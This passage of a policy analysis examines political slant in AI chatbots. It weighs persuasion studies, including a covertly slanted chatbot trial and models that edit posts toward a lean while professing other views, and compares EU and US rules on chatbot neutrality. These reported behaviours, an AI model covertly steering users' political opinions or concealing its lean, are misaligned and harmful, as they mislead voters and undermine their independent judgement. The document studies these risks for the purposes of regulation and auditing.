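Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their trial is the best evidence so far on hidden slant, but the estimate is less precise than "1 percentage point" sounds. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin, but an effect of 0.034 would still be hard to distinguish from zero or from twice that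 amount.

The comparison group also used a chatbot, which may have had a political lean of its own. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding slant to an ordinary chatbot. It cannot show whether any lean in the ordinary chatbot shifted both groups' opinions in the same direction.

### Why the results differ

The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in exposure to the arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment ensures that participants receive the message. In the eight-week trial, users who never mentioned the policy received no argument about it, and most conversations with chatbots are not about politics.

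About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures quoted in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Far fewer people may want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so with an AI. That figure is second-hand and may reflect how the invitation reached them.

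Whether the chatbot is trying to persuade also matters, but the evidence on this conflicts. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side clearly moved people towards it. When the same models only gave people information, any effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance was worth detecting. The second result is reassuring about an unintended lean.

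By contrast, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without any instruction to persuade reduced conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points, about as much as one that tried to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence was much less effective. In another experiment, Fisher and colleagues found that politically biased chatbots moved users' opinions and budget choices towards the bias, even when this went against users' party loyalty. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises that work and attributes the bias mainly to framing, for instance in terms of security or fairness.

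These results are consistent with each other if the selection of facts matters more than the intention behind it. Accurate facts about a false conspiracy theory nearly all count against it, while a chatbot that informs people about a tax proposal will usually give some reasons on each side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The AI made about 12 when limited to human speed and message length, and about 37 without those limits. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false. To judge whether an answer could persuade, an auditor should therefore count its claims for each side as well as check its tone.

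How much a slanted answer changes opinions depends on the subject, because people hold some opinions more firmly than others. By election day, most Americans had known about Trump for years, but few had thought much about psychedelic drugs. Claude's users were most likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lesser-known contests, where opinions may also be easiest to change.

Persuasiveness also varies by model, so two chatbots with the same measured lean could have different effects on opinion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

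Changes in individual opinions shift the average only if they don't cancel out. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so average opinion would not have moved if supporters and opponents of the policy were equally numerous and equally persuadable. A chatbot that favours one party pushes all its users in the same direction. When memory tilts a chatbot's answers towards the user's own side, the effect on opinion may be smallest, since in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but never increased it. However, Lin and colleagues found that people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate came to prefer that candidate slightly more strongly.

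Warning people that a chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them has a limited effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intention to persuade made the AI less persuasive on 60 British policy issues, but *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference from a similar announcement. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), two political scientists at Leiden University, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. A notice beside Grok's political replies might therefore help, but would probably leave most of the effect in place. It could also make people resist accurate information, as the warning did in the Leiden experiment, where ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions.

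### From individual to collective opinion

A small effect on each person could grow if people pass it on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined this with tests of AI models and a separate computer simulation. Neither measured whether real people's opinions changed.

The researchers asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the original meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to move posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Yet when asked directly, the models expressed a positive view of atheism. Researchers who only ask a chatbot for its opinions could therefore misjudge the direction of its influence.

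The researchers also sent Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, along with the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature. Of the claims Grok added to pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. When the researchers removed the instruction to give "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives, neither difference remained statistically significant.

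The simulation shows what such biases might do in a network. Each simulated person repeatedly averages her starting opinion, with weight *λ*, and what her contacts appear to think after the AI has edited their posts. In the simplest version, where everyone has the same *λ*, people exert as much influence as they receive and the AI edits every post, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial bias multiplied by

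A = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here *m* is the share of the original opinion that editing preserves. If *m* is 90 percent and people give their starting opinion a weight of 30 percent, A is 1.9. If they give it a weight of 10 percent, A is 4.7.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom used AI to edit their posts, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. In the simplest version of the model, this ratio, A, is always below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their own starting opinion. A ratio of 8.9 would therefore require a weight of about 10 percent or less, and many voters give their starting opinions of parties more weight than that. The simulation also concerns posts that other people read, whereas most ChatGPT answers are private and spread only if users repeat them. The result is a reason to study amplification,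 but a provider should not multiply its own estimates by 8.9.

### A small shift in a close election

A small shift in opinion could change the result of a close election. Suppose that 10 million people vote, one in ten of them asks the same chatbot about the election, and its slanted answers move 1 percent of these users from party B to party A. Each of these 10,000 voters takes a vote from B and adds one to A, so the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. In a two-party race, A would then win if it would otherwise have lost by fewer than 20,000 votes. In a 150-seat parliament with proportional representation, 10,000 votes amount to about 15 percent of a seat.

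All three numbers are assumptions. One in ten resembles the result of the Dutch survey, which covered all AI tools. The 1 percent comes from the eight-week trial and treats a changed opinion on one policy as a changed vote. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Effect on the margin between A and B |
|---|---|
| No change | 20,000 votes |
| Half the users get answers that push equally hard towards B | 0 |
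| Only one in five of these changes of opinion becomes a changed vote | 4,000 |
| Only 14% of the shift remains on election day | 2,800 |
| The lean and its effect are a tenth as strong | 2,000 |
| Three in ten voters use chatbots with the same lean | 60,000 |
| Half of all voters ask the same chatbot | 100,000 |

If the lean is a tenth as strong and only one changed opinion in five becomes a vote, the effect falls to 400 votes. It could fall further because voters also get information from parties, newspapers and friends. The provider can narrow this range considerably because it knows how many users ask about the election and can test how strongly the answers lean. It knows much less about how many users vote differently as a result.

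Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, the effects should already be visible, and finds no evidence that they are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influencing people in the real world is harder than persuading them in a study. These are good arguments against expecting a 21-point swing, but the absence of visible effects is only weak evidence against a shift of 0.2 points, because no ordinary election poll could detect one.

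### What a provider could write about probability and severity

A provider should not give political skew one overall rating, as TikTok did with its "Online Engagement Risks". The evidence supports different judgements for different kinds of answer:

| Risk | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers omit parties or explain one side less fully | The provider can measure it directly | Depends on how many people receive such answers, even if nobody changes their mind |
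| A mild lean in informative answers changes votes | Low for each user | Usually low, but high if it changes a very close result |
| Answers argue for one side in a contest voters know little about | Moderate if the chatbot gives such answers | Moderate, because the shift may be large at first but fades |
| A changed instruction makes the whole service argue for one side | Low with strict controls on changes, otherwise uncertain | High shortly before an election, because a new vote is rarely possible |

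The first risk falls under Article 34(1)(b), on media pluralism. If a chatbot never mentions a party that fits a voter's views, the voter receives a narrower range of information, whether or not her vote changes. Persuasion experiments matter much more for point (c), on electoral processes. A provider that cited the eight-week trial to dismiss both points would have addressed only point (c).

If a chatbot leans mildly, its provider could defensibly write that the lean probably changes few individual votes and that an effect on a very close election is possible but unproven. The provider could not defensibly write that the trial showed slant to be harmless. A critic could not fairly apply the 21 points from an open conversation to every chatbot user.

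Nobody has yet measured what happens when most people use the same few models for years. The models tested in *IssueBench* mostly shared a political lean, and if nearly everyone uses such models, researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison. Journalists and politicians use them too, so a shared lean could reach people who never open a chatbot. It might also affect which problems voters consider important rather than which party they prefer, but the experiments described here tested opinions on issues the researchers had chosen.

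This gap is partly due to sample size. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference between them when opinion is about evenly split. They need fewer if they also know what people thought beforehand. Few universities can afford a trial of that size lasting months, but OpenAI could recruit that many people from its users. Deliberately adding slant before an election would be indefensible, but the company could give one group of consenting users a less slanted version, keep another group on the current one, and survey both before and after the campaign.

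## The Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and US procurement rules

The DSA makes a provider look for political skew in its chatbot's answers, but no article requires the answers to be neutral. Three other sets of rules might go further. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the most powerful technology companies, and its AI Act regulates AI models and systems, but neither mentions neutrality. Since 2025 the US government has required the language models it buys to be politically neutral. That requirement applies only to government purchases, so it doesn't cover the ChatGPT account a voter uses at home.

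### When a chatbot could make its owner a gatekeeper

A company becomes a gatekeeper in the legal sense because of a particular "core platform service", such as a search engine, an app store or a social network. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the first review of the DMA, gives the numerical thresholds:

- the company has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one;
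- the service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three financial years.

OpenAI easily meets the DMA's market value test. ChatGPT search now has far more users than the DMA requires, but it hasn't had them for long enough, since its reported average passed 45 million only after March 2025. If 2025 counts as the first year above the threshold, 2027 will be the third year it needs, so OpenAI could not meet the numerical test before early 2028.

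After a market investigation, the Commission can designate a company that misses the thresholds, as it did with Apple for the iPad's operating system in April 2024. It can also impose a limited set of duties on a company it expects to become entrenched, though it had never done so by the time of the review. A company above the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission accepted that argument for Gmail and Outlook.com.

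Generative AI is not on the DMA's list of core platform services, so ChatGPT would have to fit an existing category for the DMA to cover it. The first candidate is the search engine, which the DMA defines in almost the same words as the DSA. *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, doubts that chatbots fit automatically, because many do not let users enter a query to search all websites. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI handled 2.1 percent of the world's search queries. The Commission puts Google's share in Europe above 90 percent. With such a small share, OpenAI is hard to describe as an entrenched search engine, however many people use its chatbot.

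The other candidate is the virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that responds to questions or tasks by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. Siri and Alexa are the usual examples. ChatGPT increasingly resembles them when it opens other companies' apps or makes purchases, but less so when it explains a party's housing policy. As an assistant it would also look much more powerful, because the obvious comparison would no longer be Google, which handles ninety percent of ordinary searches. The Commission says it is monitoring whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants and whether it needs to investigate adding AI as a new category.

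No formal step to designate OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA is publicly known. *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman on 30 July as saying that a "gatekeeper" designation was possible for both ChatGPT and Roblox. The article probably confuses the DMA with the DSA. Stan reported the same day that the planned step was under the DSA, and the designations a month later were made under that law. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the DSA decision on ChatGPT has made a later DMA designation more plausible, provided OpenAI meets the DMA's tests.

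Designation as a gatekeeper would do little about political skew. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above competitors', must get users' consent before combining their personal data across certain services, and must let rivals connect to its operating system. These duties protect competitors and business customers. A political party is neither, so a chatbot that always recommended the same party would not breach the ban on self-preferencing.

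The DMA requires one independent audit that bears on personalisation. Under Article 15, within six months of designation, a gatekeeper must submit an audited report on how it profiles consumers and publish an overview, and it must update both every year. For ChatGPT, this report could explain whether OpenAI infers users' politics from their conversations, but it would not have to show what ChatGPT then tells a Green voter and a conservative about the same tax. The Commission's review found that the public overviews vary widely in detail, and one respondent to its consultation asked for the reports to also cover recommender algorithms and services that use generative AI.

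### Google's search data and the range of sources

The DMA already affects chatbots through Google, the only gatekeeper for search. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's first version of the dataset left out 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, and Google refused to share it with chatbot providers. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision setting out what Google must do instead.

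Chatbots with a search function can now apply. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU and either two years of experience there or, for newer companies, more than €50 million in investment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, so it would meet the two-year condition by now if it offered the feature in the EU from the start. Google may charge the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, and in exceptional cases it may charge very large search engines more. It must announce its prices by January 2027.

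Recipients may use the data to understand queries better, decide which websites to index, and rank and retrieve pages. They may not use it to train general-purpose models or to copy Google's results systematically. The decision can therefore affect which pages a chatbot retrieves before it answers, but it does not change the political lean of the underlying model.

It could widen or narrow the range of sources. Better data may help a small European search engine or chatbot survive, which would give the public more services to choose from. But if these services all learn from the clicks of Google's users, they may end up ranking the same pages highly. A chatbot that learned to rank pages from Google's data could also pick up some of the overrepresentation of the far right that Damião and colleagues found in search results. The ban on copying should limit this problem but not remove it, because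 a ranking system can learn a general preference without reproducing any particular results page.

The privacy rules also make the data least useful for local politics, where the Dutch municipal test suggests chatbots most need improvement. Google must delete searches that contain rare terms or are unusually long, and it must blur details until each user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. A prime minister's name will remain in the data after this filtering, but the name of a town council candidate probably won't.

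Recipients have to pass an independent audit before they receive any data, another within six months, and one every year after that. The auditor checks whether they keep the data separate, secure and anonymous, but nobody checks whether the answers became more or less varied. OpenAI could pass this audit and still receive a negative conclusion on its DSA risk assessment, or the reverse.

A parallel European Commission decision opens 11 features of Google's Android system to competing AI services. If people can use a rival assistant on their phones as easily as Google's own, external pluralism is more likely, but only if the assistants' answers differ politically. Most of the models in *IssueBench* leaned the same way, so a choice among five of them might offer little political variety.

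According to the European Commission's press release, specification proceedings clarify how a gatekeeper must comply and do not lead to fines, so neither decision punishes Google for its past conduct. A company that then fails to comply risks a separate investigation and a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act and risks from the model

The AI Act applies to language models as well as to products built with them. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. All of these providers must publish a summary of the training content. The summary may help researchers see which websites a developer relied on, but they cannot infer the political balance of a chatbot's answers from that of its training data.

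The AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as it did for the leading chatbots' models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

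"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in the DSA. The AI Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small and outdated models also have political leans, so a provider could argue that a lean in its newest model doesn't depend on those capabilities and is an ordinary fault rather than a systemic risk under the Act. That argument would fail under Article 34 of the DSA, which requires only that the risk stem from the service.

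The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, singles out four risks. Three have little to do with politics: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

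An unintended slant does not fit this description well, because nobody has a strategy when a model describes one party's housing policy more warmly as a result of its training data. A provider that follows the code would test how persuasive its model can be when someone tries to use it for manipulation, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. It could run that test thoroughly without checking which party the model favours by default. Persuasiveness and default slant are separate properties, so a model that scores as unpersuasive may still lean in every answer.

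A slant that the owner has chosen is closer to manipulation, particularly if the company conceals it and aims it at voters. xAI has signed the part of the code that covers these risks, so it could not dismiss them as irrelevant to Grok. But openly giving a chatbot a political line is different from deceiving the public, and the code does not define the boundary between the two.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is not the system's aim, but it still requires a manipulative or deceptive technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. A mild political lean in an informative answer would rarely meet all three conditions.

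Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now has criticised the neglect of fundamental rights. His criticism has some basis, at least on media pluralism. The code calls for providers to consider risks beyond the four it names, including risks to fundamental rights, but lets them decide which of these are systemic. A company with limited time will examine the four named risks first. The gap matters less for ChatGPT because the DSA explicitly names pluralism and elections.

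#### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act's high-risk category includes any AI system "intended to be used" to sway how people vote or how an election or referendum turns out. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, after the Dutch provincial elections and the French presidential election in spring 2027.

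The most important word is "intended", which refers to the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and documentation. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a voter who asks it to choose a party does not turn it into a system intended to influence votes. A chatbot that a party activist builds to win over undecided voters fits that description much more clearly. The makers of a voting aid such as keus.nl would probably say that they want to inform people, not influence them, so the Dutch minister's suggestion that the high-risk category could help depends on whether regulators accept that distinction. They might reject it because a tool that directs CDA voters to the PVV, as in the AP's test, influences votes whatever its maker intended.

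#### Models inside a designated service

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models built into a very large platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk framework. Regulators should presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This avoids assessing the same risk twice, but a poor DSA assessment may then be the only one that addresses political skew.

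The presumption applies only where the model is part of the designated service. On the narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation, advice that the model writes without a web search falls outside the DSA, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply to it directly. But those duties barely address unintended political skew, so a voter who received such advice would have little protection under either law. The two laws were supposed to complement each other, so this gap is a good reason for the Commission to choose the broader reading.

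### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

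Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's ban on manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's neutrality rule thus names an idea its drafters oppose. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the sentence but leaves out DEI.

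Under the guidance, a vendor has to supply at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often with test results;
- instructions for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more can ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests such as paired political prompts, and an account of what the content filters block. It should avoid demanding the model's weights. It may also ask about changes the company made to comply with foreign regulation. If OpenAI altered a model to reduce a risk it had identified under the DSA, it might have to tell its American government customers. The guidance does not make such a change a breach, but a company may hesitate if it might have to explain the change to officials who regard the DSA as censorship.

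Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and they must write the principles into new contracts. They should treat compliance with the principles as a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

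#### Agencies have written different rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains the strictest of the published clauses discussed here. An AI system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". This covers unintended bias as well as bias the developer chose, whereas the executive order refers to judgments that developers encode intentionally. The contractor must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds a material bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't do so in time, the department can withhold payment, switch off some functions or end the contract.

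The clause refers to "Government-defined test suites" but does not give a benchmark, so the customer decides what counts as balance. The department's clause also excludes contracts for outside organisations to run the department's facilities, so it covers less of the department's work than its wording might suggest.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, moved in the other direction. Its June 2026 draft clause prohibited contractors from intentionally adding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources or system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). These are most of the stages at which slant can enter an answer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about the draft, and the principles were one of the disputed subjects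 (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

The final version drops that prohibition and most references to the principles. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. A test for unsolicited content could catch remarks like Grok's about South Africa in replies about baseball, which paired essay requests would miss.

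The GSA clause, a temporary departure from the agency's normal regulations, took effect on 19 October 2026. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking will follow. One day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the principles. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. Two agencies may therefore buy the same model under noticeably different conditions.

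The US procurement rules do not directly affect what the public reads. The budget office's guidance explicitly excludes private uses of AI, and a company could sell the government a version with its own system prompt. But the company might prefer to train one model that satisfies every customer. In that case the rules could influence the answers European voters receive, with no European regulator involved.

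### A neutrality condition and a duty to assess risk

Suppose a chatbot has an unintended lean. When undecided users ask it to compare two parties, it describes party A more favourably in 60 percent of answers and party B in 40 percent. The company has tested the chatbot carefully, reduced party A's share from 70 percent and published the result.

Under the DSA, the company could well receive a positive conclusion, because it looked for the risk and took reasonable measures against it. Under the Department of Energy's clause, the remaining lean could still be a breach if the department considered it systematic and material. The executive order is more lenient, since nobody introduced the lean deliberately. The GSA's "reasonable efforts" are close to the DSA's "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but the GSA's wording concerns factual answers and doesn't mention pluralism.

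A company might deliberately give its chatbot a political lean and disclose it beside every answer. The executive order allows partisan judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", but it also says models should be neutral tools, so the vendor could not be sure of complying. The Department of Energy's clause has no exception for disclosure. Under the DSA, disclosure would count as a measure against the risk, and the auditor would have to decide whether it was enough.

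A neutrality condition is easier to state and gives a buyer a quick remedy. It is harder to apply fairly, because someone has to choose the benchmark, and in the American system that is an executive branch led by a party politician. The free-expression objection is weaker when a government buys a tool for its own staff than when it regulates what the public may read, but the risk of a partisan test remains. The DSA leaves the first choice of benchmark to the provider, which has an incentive to choose a convenient one. The provider's results eventually become public, whereas an American vendor has to give its results only to its customer.

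The DSA is the only one of the European rules that requires a provider to examine ordinary, unintended political skew. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 services that are subject to the DSA's strictest duties.

| Rules | Who must comply | What someone tests | Who checks | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Designated very large platforms and search engines | Whether the provider assessed and reduced systemic risks, including to pluralism and elections | Independent auditor; the Commission | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
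| Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers, such as Google for search | Fair competition, access to data and users' consent; viewpoints are not covered | The Commission; auditors for profiling reports and shared search data | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, more for repeated breaches |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Dangerous capabilities, including harmful manipulation | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
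| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Mainly providers of systems intended to influence votes | Risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight | National authorities | For companies other than small ones, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US budget-office guidance | Federal agencies, and through contracts their vendors | Accuracy and ideological neutrality | The purchasing agency | Loss of payment or of the contract |
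| US Department of Energy clause | Most of the department's AI contractors | Systematic favouring of a party or viewpoint by default | The contractor, then the department | Free correction, withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| US GSA clause | Vendors of language models under GSA contracts | Reasonable efforts at factual accuracy; possible tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content | The government | Suspension of use; other contract remedies |
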